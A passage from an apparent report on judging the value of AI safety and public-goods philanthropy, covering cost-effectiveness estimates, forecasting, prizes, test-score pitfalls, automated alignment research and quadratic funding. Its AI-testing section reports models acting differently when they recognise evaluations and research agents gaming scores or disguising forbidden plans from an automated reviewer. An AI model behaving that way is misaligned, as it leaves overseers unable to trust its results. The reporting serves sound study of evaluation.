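| 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 800 million | 10 | $10 million |

The charities that GiveWell recommends save a life for around $5,000, so a donor who could give to them instead should look for the result in the first row. But American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so even the last row would be acceptable by their standard.

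Nobody can observe which row is right. Even a researcher who could experiment on copies of the world would need about 100 billion in each group for a fall from 5% to 4.9999% to be as large as the typical error from chance.

Published estimates therefore start from assumptions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) assumes a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At the same rate, $100 million would lower it by one in a million, the figure in the second row of the table. Greaves and MacAskill consider these numbers conservative. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) makes a deliberately pessimistic assumption about existential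 risk in general: all human effort over a thousand years could change the probability by one percentage point, and each dollar contributes a proportional share. On that assumption, $100 million lowers the probability by about two in a trillion, and saving one life in expectation costs around $6 billion. Both papers also count future generations, which makes the benefit vastly larger but leaves the fall in probability just as uncertain.

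Breaking the probability into steps makes the guesswork easier to inspect. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5%, the programme has a 10% chance of finding a method that works, and there is a 20% chance that developers adopt the method and would not have had it otherwise. Suppose also that adopting it lowers the chance of disaster by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a one-in-a-million chance that the programme prevents a disaster. If each number is three times too high, the cost per expected life saved is 81 times greater, about $1 million instead of $12,500.

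A funder can check some of the steps within a few years, such as whether a method works on today's models and whether developers use it. The 5% cancels out when a funder compares two programmes aimed at the same disaster, so the estimates are more useful for choosing among safety grants than for deciding between safety and malaria nets.

### Counting papers, people and adoption

Papers and trainees are the easiest results to count. MATS, a programme that trains people in alignment research, reports that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety. But people apply because they already want to do this work, and some would have entered the field without MATS. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, then comparing those admitted with those turned away, would show how many. Papers are a worse measure, because a paper that changes how every developer trains its models counts the same as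 one that nobody uses.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built a cost-effectiveness model of its own training programmes and events. The model estimates how much research participants would do with and without each programme. It measures this in years of research, weighted by the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and how soon the work would happen. Short events at a large AI conference received some of the highest scores and appeared far more cost-effective per dollar than paying a scientist's salary.

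Such a result comes from simple arithmetic. If a $10,000 dinner for 100 established researchers raised each one's chance of spending ten years on safety by one percentage point, it would yield ten expected years of research at $1,000 a year, while hiring a scientist might cost $200,000 a year. If the dinner raised the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, each year of research would cost $100,000, and most of the advantage would be gone. No one has measured which effect is closer to the truth. The model also doesn't estimate how much a year of research lowers the risk.

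In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model that goes as far as estimating the value of preventing a catastrophe. Users enter the chance that a project has no effect and the chance that it makes matters worse. With plausible settings, most simulated projects achieve nothing, and rare successes account for nearly all of the average value. This seems realistic, but it means a funder could back dozens of well-chosen projects and see no success.

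Adoption by AI developers is closer to the result that matters. A funder can look for its grantees' methods and tests in the safety reports that developers publish with their models. It could also ask developers which outside findings delayed or changed a release. But adoption doesn't show that the grant was necessary, since a company with hundreds of capable engineers might have had the same idea a few months later. In that case, the grant deserves credit only for bringing the safeguard forward by those months.

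### Expert opinion, forecasts, reviews and prizes

Experts can estimate the size of a risk, but they disagree far too much for their estimates to show the effect of one programme. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. That difference of 5 percentage points is 50,000 times the effect of a programme that would change the risk by one in a million.

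Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, disagree with AI experts about the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate, with payments for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. When the Institute later checked the short-term questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that accuracy on those questions did not show which group's extinction forecasts to trust.

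Forecasts are more useful when the outcome will be known soon. Before making a grant, a funder could ask forecasters how likely two leading developers are to use the proposed method by 2028, with the grant and without it. If the funder then chose by lottery among several similar projects, it could check both sets of forecasts against what happened. It would learn which forecasters to trust and roughly how much difference its grants make.

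Reviews of past grants can catch simpler failures. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many small AI safety projects. He judged that about half had gone at least as well as expected, and he found too little information to judge about a quarter. The missing information is the most useful finding, because a funder can easily fix it by requiring grantees to publish what they did. But a project can go as planned and still have no effect on risk. A reviewer who knows how things turned out may also think success was more predictable than it was.

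A donor could also pay for safety work after it is done, for example by promising $50 million in 2031 for whichever work from 2026 to 2028 has proved most useful. By then, judges would know which findings held up and which ones developers adopted. Researchers who need money sooner could sell investors a share of any future prize.

Awarding prizes after the work is done makes research somewhat easier to judge, but it doesn't help judges tell whether a project prevented a disaster. It also rewards reckless bets, as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argued in 2022, because a prize can't be negative. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $30 million of harm. On average it does $10 million of harm. But if the prize equals the good done, its backers can expect $5 million on average, because they don't pay for the damage. To correct for this, judges would have to deduct harms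 that a project risked but didn't cause, which are as hard to estimate as the benefits. Prizes therefore best suit low-risk work, such as developing a better test for an existing problem.

### What test scores can hide

Safety tests can mislead funders about progress, even though they give quick, comparable numbers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran dozens of language models through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined the results into one score for general capability, and checked how closely various safety tests followed that score. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and had a correlation of about 0.8. A funder who used TruthfulQA to measure progress would tend to see scores rise as companies trained more capable models, even if nobody had done any safety research.

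In other tests, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, did not reliably rise with capability. More capable models also had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so they were less safe on that measure. Ren and colleagues recommended using safety tests whose scores don't simply follow capability.

Research since then has found ways to improve safety scores without raising capability, but it has also shown that these scores can be misleading because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from real use, though less reliably than people could. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained a version of OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by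 hiding mistakes or quietly breaking rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised the tests more often, and further experiments showed that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour. The improvement in real use is therefore probably smaller than in the tests.

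Passing one test may also be weak evidence of safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that training methods tuned to a single safety test did not carry over to others, while methods tuned to several different tests did.

Scores on written tests of biological risk are useful only if a model that does well on them can also help someone in a laboratory. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for a study of this link, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The study is cheap compared with the programmes that rely on such scores.

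Defences are easier to test directly. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA, and 36 sent them. A funder that paid for better screening of orders could repeat the test to see whether fewer suppliers sent the pieces.

Cyberattacks are common enough that defences against them can be tested in a randomised trial. Suppose 1,000 hospitals apply for help with their computer security, and 500 are chosen by lottery to receive it. If 5% of hospitals suffer a serious attack each year, the 500 without help should suffer about 50 attacks in two years. If the help prevents half of all attacks, the 500 with help should suffer about 25, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The trial would show whether the help works against ordinary criminals, but we would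 learn little from it about preventing a single huge attack on a power grid.

### When AI systems do the research

Chen and colleagues used their tests to find out whether AI agents could do alignment research. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document).

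Five agents worked on each failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. An agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received its scores on three to five safety tests. It could see the other agents' results before trying again. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any test showed no improvement. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on the tests, and disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

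For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended trial conversations.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These people submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to write down one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

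An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. A full run of five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, and a single idea from a researcher could cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods in the main results came from these attempts.

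In a smaller trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison overstates the agent's success because it had been trying to improve the score on that audit. Two of the three researchers also have ties to Anthropic, so an independent replication is worth funding.

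The results cover only failures that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests cannot settle the most important judgements in alignment. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from tests on weaker systems or in artificial situations, then decide whether all the evidence together shows that the system is safe. People are bad at checking such decisions. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers could therefore leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

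Large amounts of automated research could also create false confidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the same model carried out all ten, there might be a 2% chance that a shared flaw makes them all wrong. Paying for another ninety studies by the same model would hardly reduce that chance. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in AI safety a disaster could be the first clear sign of one.

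Paying people to raise scores on existing tests is therefore becoming a poor use of grants. Developers can buy that work for less than the price of a laptop, so they hardly need a charity to fund it. Grants can do more by funding work on problems that have no good test yet, independent checks of automated research, and attempts to disprove reassuring results. Chen and colleagues also want tests for rare or new failures, because their agents can't work on a failure that nobody can measure.

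Cheap AI agents won't make whole research projects cheap, because agents can do only part of the work. If $60 of every $100 in a research budget pays for work that agents can do, and the price of that work falls from $150 an hour to $4, the project will still cost about $42 for every $100 it cost before. Falling prices are also a reason to hold some money back, since it would buy more research later, though it might come too late to prevent harm.

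### Whether safety work speeds up AI

A serious objection to all of this research is that it can speed up the development of dangerous systems. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano and colleagues (2017) developed it partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model that continued text into ChatGPT, a product that millions of people wanted. Its success drew enormous investment into AI.

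Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had still done more good than harm, since others would soon have found a similar method and its effect on the pace of progress was modest. That may be right, but even a small speed-up can outweigh the benefit of safety work. Suppose each extra month of preparation before dangerous AI arrives lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A programme that lowers the chance by one in a million then does net harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 45 minutes. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so $100 million spent directly on development would pay for an hour or two of it. On these assumptions, a $100 million programme would do net harm if around half of its money in effect went into making AI more capable.

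The assumptions could easily be wrong in either direction. If society wasted the extra month, losing it would do no harm. If the programme's benefit were ten times larger, it could bring dangerous AI forward by more than seven hours and still do more good than harm.

Automated research makes the objection stronger. The same kind of agent that improves safety scores can improve capability scores, and capability is usually easier to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may progress more slowly than capability for this reason. Their check on general ability rejects methods that make a model worse, but it would pass a method that made the model much more capable.

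A funder can reduce the problem by choosing work with little commercial value. Better masks, DNA screening and vaccines do almost nothing to make AI more capable. Tests for dangerous behaviour carry some risk, since a developer can use any good test as a target, but most of their results are of little use for building a stronger model. The hardest grants to judge are for training methods that make models more reliable, because customers also pay for reliability. For those grants, a funder could require researchers to report gains in capability alongside gains in safety, and favour methods that improve safety without increasing capability.

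## Public goods that markets underfund

Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people who never paid for it, and a published safety method can help every AI developer at once. Economists call these public goods because one person can use them without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep people from using them. Street lights are a familiar example. Companies can't easily charge the people who benefit from them, so a town council or a donor usually has to pay.

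### A patent, a dataset and a chatbot

A vaccine's formula passes the first test, since a factory in India can use it without taking anything from a factory in Belgium. A patent makes the formula fail the second test, usually for about twenty years, because the owner can stop others from using it. A donor who bought the patent and let anyone use the formula would turn it into a public good. The doses would still be private goods, though each vaccinated child also slightly protects the neighbours, whether or not they paid.

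An open health dataset is a public good once it is online, because one person's use leaves no less for others and anyone can use it. Patient records are harder to provide as a public good, because researchers may have to apply for access to protect patients' privacy, and those who aren't approved can't use the data.

Free access to a commercial AI model is a private good, because each answer uses chip time that could have served someone else, and the company can close an account or start charging at any time. Paying for such access may still be a worthwhile donation. A model that anyone can download is much closer to a public good, although its users need their own computers and criminals can download it too.

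*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) uses a looser definition, under which a public good is anything for which serving one more person costs much less than the average cost of creating it. The vaccine formula is then a public good even while it is under patent. The owner must charge enough to recover research costs, and that price excludes people the formula could have helped at almost no extra cost.

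### Why people wait for someone else to pay

Suppose an extra $1,000 spent on a town's epidemic warning system would be worth $5 to each of its 1,000 residents. The benefits would total $5,000, but no resident would pay $1,000 for something worth $5, and each would rather let the others pay. A company can't sell the warnings either, because anyone who hears one can pass it on. Giving residents cash doesn't change this, as with the $49 payments in the 2060 example.

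The shortfall grows with the size of the group. People who give separately stop when the next dollar is worth less than a dollar to the person who values it most, but the town should keep giving until the next dollar is worth only a dollar to all residents combined. If all 1,000 residents have the same needs, private giving stops when another dollar would still bring the town $1,000 of benefit.

Governments can tax people to pay for public goods, but majority votes underfund goods that matter a great deal to only a few people. For example, a research programme might cost each of 10,000 voters $20 and be worth $10,000 to each of the 100 who have a rare disease. It would produce $1 million of benefit for $200,000, but it would lose by 9,900 votes to 100. National governments also have little reason to pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners. Charities can fill some of these gaps.

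### When a public good reduces a harm of AI

A distributor that must deal with the downsides of AI needs to know whether AI causes or worsens the problem a public good addresses. DNA screening qualifies, but research on Alzheimer's disease doesn't, because AI doesn't cause the disease.

Many public goods reduce a harm of AI and have other benefits too. If a warning system prevented $100 million of losses a year from natural outbreaks and $20 million from outbreaks that AI had made possible, a sixth of its benefit would come from reducing AI harm. A distributor that aims only to reduce AI harms should count the $20 million and compare it with what the money spent on the system would achieve elsewhere, while one with a broader aim can count the whole $120 million.

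Some public goods can also make AI more dangerous, because anyone can use them, including people who intend harm. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) changed a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Making a molecule is much harder than designing one on a computer, but a funder of open toxicity data should still check how someone could use the data to poison people.

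### Grants and prizes

Most charities fund public goods with grants, which pay for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Grants suit work whose best uses nobody can foresee. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, give the example of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that opened in 1971. Half a century later, its data made possible AlphaFold2, the AI system that transformed the prediction of those shapes. No funder in 1971 could have written a contract for AlphaFold2. But with a grant, the funder has to pick the right people and loses the money if they fail.

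With a prize, the funder describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. The funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed and pays nothing for failed attempts. Describing the result well enough is the difficult part. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, managed this for software security because it could plant flaws in widely used open-source programs and count how many the entrants' AI systems found. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. The winning team received $4 million. The organisers also had the finalists release their systems for anyone to use; otherwise, the prize might have paid for a private product.

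Small teams may be unable to work for years for only a chance at a prize, so DARPA also paid seven small companies up to $1 million each to take part. Combining grants and prizes in this way seems sensible for most defences against AI misuse.

It is harder to show that prizes produce work that would not have happened anyway. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Prizes attracted more entrants and were followed by better patents in the same fields, even when the society chose the fields by rotation rather than because they were already promising. Medals seemed to attract inventors more than money did, which is relevant to donors deciding how much prize money to offer.

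### The pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a stated price, if it meets a stated standard. Unlike the winner of a prize, the maker earns money only on units that someone wants to use. Companies stay out of poor countries' markets partly because they fear that, once they have paid for research and a factory, a large buyer will push the price down to little more than the cost of making each unit. The commitment addresses this fear by setting the price before they invest.

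The first large trial of the idea was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and killed more than half a million young children a year in the early 2000s. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Under the scheme, which began in 2009, companies signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries with vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. The $1.5 billion raised the price companies received to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses, and companies that promised more doses got a larger share of the subsidy.

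*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives about $2,100 a life. That excludes the basic price of the vaccine, which donors and the countries themselves also paid. At three doses a child and up to $3.50 a dose, the basic price adds nearly $1.6 billion and raises the figure to about $4,400 a life.

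People disagree about how many of those lives the commitment saved. Critics such as the health-policy scholar Donald Light and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières pointed out that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK. Both companies had developed their vaccines largely for rich countries before the scheme began, and an earlier version of Pfizer's had been on sale in the United States since 2000. On this view, donors overpaid two wealthy companies for existing vaccines and could have bargained for a lower price.

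Kremer, who helped to devise such commitments, and his colleagues reply that the scheme was meant to get factories built as well as to encourage research. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Both vaccines became available at around the same time, but the rotavirus vaccine had no advance commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two vaccines, and the rotavirus vaccine had its own problems with supply and with trials in poor countries.

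The third vaccine came from the Serum Institute of India about a decade after the scheme began and cost $2 a dose. Here the commitment may well have encouraged a company to develop a new vaccine, though the Gates Foundation had also paid for part of the development directly.

The critics are right that the scheme did not cause the first two vaccines to be developed, but it probably brought them to poor children sooner, as its defenders argue. If four-fifths of the 700,000 lives would have been saved without it, the subsidy still saved 140,000, at about $10,700 each, not counting the basic price of the extra doses.

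A distributor could use the same method against engineered diseases. It might promise to buy 50 million reusable masks at $20 each if they block a stated share of particles and nurses can wear them for a full shift. If nobody made such a mask, the distributor would keep its $1 billion. But manufacturers will build factories only if they trust the buyer to have the money years later. A foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI company would have to set cash aside to convince them.

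### Quadratic funding

In all of these methods, the funder decides which goods to buy. Quadratic funding, mentioned earlier under the name Liberal Radicalism, leaves that choice to small donors. In the formula of Buterin and colleagues, a project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the gifts of n people. That is why the hundred gifts of $1 in the earlier example became $10,000, while the single gift of $100 stayed at $100.

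The formula is meant to remove the temptation to let others pay. If one of the hundred donors gives another cent, the project receives about $1 more, so she will keep giving as long as another dollar for the project is worth more than a cent to her. When all hundred donors stop at that point, spending is at the right level, because the project's last dollar is worth a cent to each of them and therefore $1 to the group.

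The donors supply only $100 of the $10,000, so the other $9,900 must come from someone else. For a philanthropist with limited money, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying a fixed fraction of the quadratic total and passing on the remaining fraction of the gifts unmatched. With a fraction of one tenth, the project gets $1,000 plus 90% of the $100 in gifts, or $1,090. Spending then stops when the last dollar is still worth about $10 to the group. That is too soon, but private giving in a group of 100 similar people would stop much sooner, when the last dollar is still worth $100 to the group.

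Fake identities can be very profitable. Suppose someone poses as 20 people and gives $1 under each name to a project that is really her own bank account. Buterin and colleagues calculate that when the fraction is one tenth, she pays $20 and gets back $40, and that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten identities. They leave out the 90% of her gifts, or $18, that the formula also returns to her. Including it, she gets back $58, and two identities are enough to make a profit.

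Real people can also conspire. A hundred people who each gave $1,000 to a sham project would receive $1 million from the quadratic part, or $10,000 each. Buterin and colleagues think such a group would tend to break up, because a member who secretly gave nothing would still get $9,801 and keep her $1,000, leaving her $801 better off than if she had paid. But the group can last if its organiser can see who gave, as they can on a platform that records gifts on a public blockchain.

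### Fake donors and popular projects

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has the longest record of using the formula. Each round has a fixed pool of matching money, usually $50,000 to $200,000. The platform scales every project's match to fit the pool, so any matching money a fraudster gets comes from the other projects.

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that about 22% of accounts in a June 2022 round with 44,886 donors were fake, up from about 6% three rounds earlier. Much of the increase came from people who opened several accounts, hoping that projects would reward their donors with free digital tokens. Most of these people were not seeking the matching money, but their extra accounts still distorted its distribution.

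Gitcoin's checks for fake accounts also penalized genuine donors. The checks flagged 16,073 accounts, although Gitcoin estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. By that estimate, at least 6,000 or so genuine donors lost their influence over the match. The team blamed the excess partly on its decision to cut back on human reviewers to save money.

In two quadratic funding rounds in October 2025, donors had to pass an identity check, and only gifts of more than $1 earned matching money, according to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that the rounds drew 1,286 donors, whose gifts of $36,657 decided where another $300,000 went. Each dollar given directed about eight dollars of someone else's money, so people still had plenty of reason to cheat.

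Honest donors can distort the result as well. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that the formula pays out too much if donors care about one another, because it was designed for people who consider only their own benefit. In their example, one project helps two people and another helps a single person with many friends, who all give for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the whole pool, although the other does more good. Six of the eight volunteer organisers they interviewed complained that Gitcoin's rounds rewarded the most popular projects.

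Miller and colleagues designed a replacement formula that gives more weight to agreement between different groups. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported. A project gets a larger match if its donors otherwise give to different projects than if they all give to the same ones. After the formula was introduced in late 2023, 32 of 38 rounds used it, alone or blended with the old one. All eight organisers thought it distributed money better. One objected that it penalises donors who independently agree on which projects are good, and half worried that people would have less reason to take part.

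This shows that organisers prefer the new formula, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the money went to better projects. Miller and colleagues also invented the formula they were judging. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a review of six years of such experiments, found no clear winners among the designs. Gitcoin used six funding methods in its 2025 round.

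Quadratic funding would probably work best in a city whose government already knows who its residents are and wants them to choose among parks, libraries and clinics. It is a poor way to pay for defences against rare disasters, because few people know which defences work. A distributor could try it with a small part of its money and keep the rest for grants, prizes and purchase commitments.

### What the OpenAI Foundation is buying

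In September and October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced three grant programmes that pay for public goods or things close to them. The largest provides more than $125 million for open scientific data on health. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some very valuable datasets are never created because no single institution has enough reason or money to pay for them. Laboratories face the same free-rider problem here as the residents did.

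One grantee, OpenADMET, will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes potential medicines. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because these properties are hard to predict. OpenADMET will also hold competitions in which AI models predict results that their makers have not seen. Funders could use these competitions to test the grant quickly, by training the same model with and without the new data and comparing its errors. A fall in the number of failed drugs would be better evidence, but it could take a decade to appear.

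CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, which cover animal tests, manufacturing and correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration. A company that has given up on a drug has little to gain from publishing its mistakes, even though doing so could save a rival years of work. The University of North Carolina will identify which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and measure how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, for use in designing personal cancer vaccines. The Foundation launched a separate programme on Alzheimer's disease in April.

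The city programme, Cities Deliver, is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation. It will make between 25 and 100 grants, of $500,000 to $2 million each, to non-profits that help city governments use AI. The Rockefeller Foundation also plans to expand earlier projects, including a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro and forecasts of dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia. A flood alert is a public good, but a chatbot that answers questions about council services is closer to a private one. The programme aims to reach up to 100 million residents, which would count everyone who received a flood alert, whether or not it helped them.

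The third programme provides $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts for small farmers in South and South-East Asia and East Africa. A forecast broadcast on the radio passes both tests. AI has made good forecasts much cheaper to produce, so weather offices that could never afford a supercomputer can now run their own forecasts. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), the money will go to six organisations that aim to reach 100 million farmers within three years.

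All three programmes may do a lot of good, but none of them mainly reduces harms caused by AI, because droughts, floods and cancer would exist without it. The best counterargument is that if AI closes off the factory and office jobs that might have lifted the farmers' children out of poverty, better harvests would partly make up for the loss.

### How to test the farm forecasts

The $60 million comes to 60 cents for each farmer in the target. If forecasts raised the average farmer's income by $1, they would help farmers more than giving them the money as cash, not counting what governments and phone companies spend on delivery. The number of farmers who receive a message is a poor measure of that gain, because many will ignore it or already know when to plant. Forecast accuracy is a better measure, and a University of Chicago team is developing benchmarks for comparing AI forecasts on each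 country's own data. Forecasts also have to arrive before planting to be useful.

The evaluation should measure farm profit, which is the value of the harvest, including what the family eats, minus the cost of seed, fertiliser and hired labour. The programme can't reach 100 million people at once, so it could choose by lottery which villages get the forecasts first. The others would keep getting whatever the national weather service already sends and join two years later. The lottery should choose whole villages rather than individual farmers, because farmers might share the forecasts with their neighbours.

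Evaluators could see within six months whether farmers had changed what and when they planted, and could measure the first profits after the harvest. They should keep measuring for at least two years, because forecasts help most in unusual seasons. In an ordinary year, most farmers would have planted at the right time anyway.

Earlier trials give some reason for optimism. In a trial covering 250 Indian villages, Burlig and colleagues gave farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned it would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops.

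The main difficulty is that a gain could be well worth 60 cents and still be too small to detect. If profits typically differ by about $800 from one farm to the next, a trial would need around 4,000 farmers in each group to detect an average gain of $50, and more if neighbouring farms have good and bad years together. Detecting a gain of $5 would take around 400,000 in each group. Satellite images could cover that many farms cheaply and show when the fields turned green, but evaluators would still need a smaller survey to estimate how much planting earlier or later was worth.

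## Whether donated money adds anything

A trial could show that the farm forecasts raise farmers' profits, but not whether farmers would have received them without the donor's $60 million. If governments would have paid for the same forecasts two years later, the donor bought farmers two extra years of forecasts and saved the governments some money. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the donation, and it is separate from whether a programme works. For example, a malaria net protects a child equally well whoever pays for it, but a donor who buys nets that a health ministry had already budgeted for adds little to the programme.

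An evaluator needs to know what would have happened to people without the programme, and what would have happened to the programme without the donor. A randomised trial can show only the first.

### A billion-dollar gift and a $400 million cut

Suppose a state plans to spend $1 billion on job-search help, and a donor gives the programme another $1 billion. The state responds by cutting its own contribution to $600 million. The programme now has $1.6 billion, $600 million more than it would have had without the gift. If each extra job costs $50,000, the donor can truthfully report that its gift paid for 20,000 jobs, but only 12,000 of them are additional, so the donor spent about $83,000 for each additional job.

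The other $400 million still benefits people. Suppose the state spends $200 million of it on hospitals, cuts taxes by $150 million and borrows $50 million less. Patients and taxpayers then receive 40% of a gift meant for jobseekers. A distributor with a broad aim could even do more good this way if the hospitals do more good per dollar than the job-search help, but almost none of these gains reduce the harms of AI.

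Nobody would see the $400 million being moved, because the governor would have other reasons for the hospital budget and the cut might be an increase that never happened.

### Why one funder's money displaces another's

Donations can displace public money, which economists call crowding out. They first worked out the theory for the opposite case, in which public money displaces private gifts. Suppose a woman gives $1,000 a year to a food bank and cares only about how much money she has left and how much the food bank can spend. The council then taxes her $300 and gives the money to the food bank. If she cuts her gift to $700, both amounts are the same as before. She preferred that combination before the tax and still does, so she cuts her gift by $300 and the food bank has no more to spend.

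A person with income y who pays tax t and gives g keeps y − t − g, and the food bank gets t + g from her. If t rises and g falls by the same amount, neither sum changes.

The result depends on her not caring how the money reaches the food bank. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a review by the economist James Andreoni, points out that people also give for the pleasure of it, or to look good. Paying a tax is a poor substitute for giving in these respects, so crowding out should be only partial. A public grant can also attract gifts (crowding in) if donors take it as a sign that the charity is good, or as assurance that an expensive building will get finished.

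A government that wants to provide a certain amount of job-search help can let a donor pay for some of it and spend the tax money it saves elsewhere. But it can't immediately cancel contracts or stop paying salaries, and its agencies fight to keep their budgets.

### How much displacement researchers have found

Estimates of how much public grants reduce private giving range from zero to nearly the full value of the grant. The studies in Andreoni's review found reductions of about 50% of the grant, 75% for a sample of more than 8,000 American charities, and close to 100% for more than 13,000 Canadian ones. In the last two studies, most of the reduction occurred because charities put less effort into fundraising once they had a grant.

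Studies that pool the research find much less crowding out. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) reports that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments and 6 cents more in other data. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* covers 60 studies and finds almost no correlation between grants and donations. The experiments are unrealistic because participants can see the tax go to the charity, whereas few taxpayers know what grants their local hospice gets. The other data can hide crowding out because an earthquake, for example, increases both public grants and private gifts to the Red Cross.

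Private donors do not seem to give more when governments spend less. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2026) found no link across 19 countries between public spending on a field of welfare and how much people gave to it.

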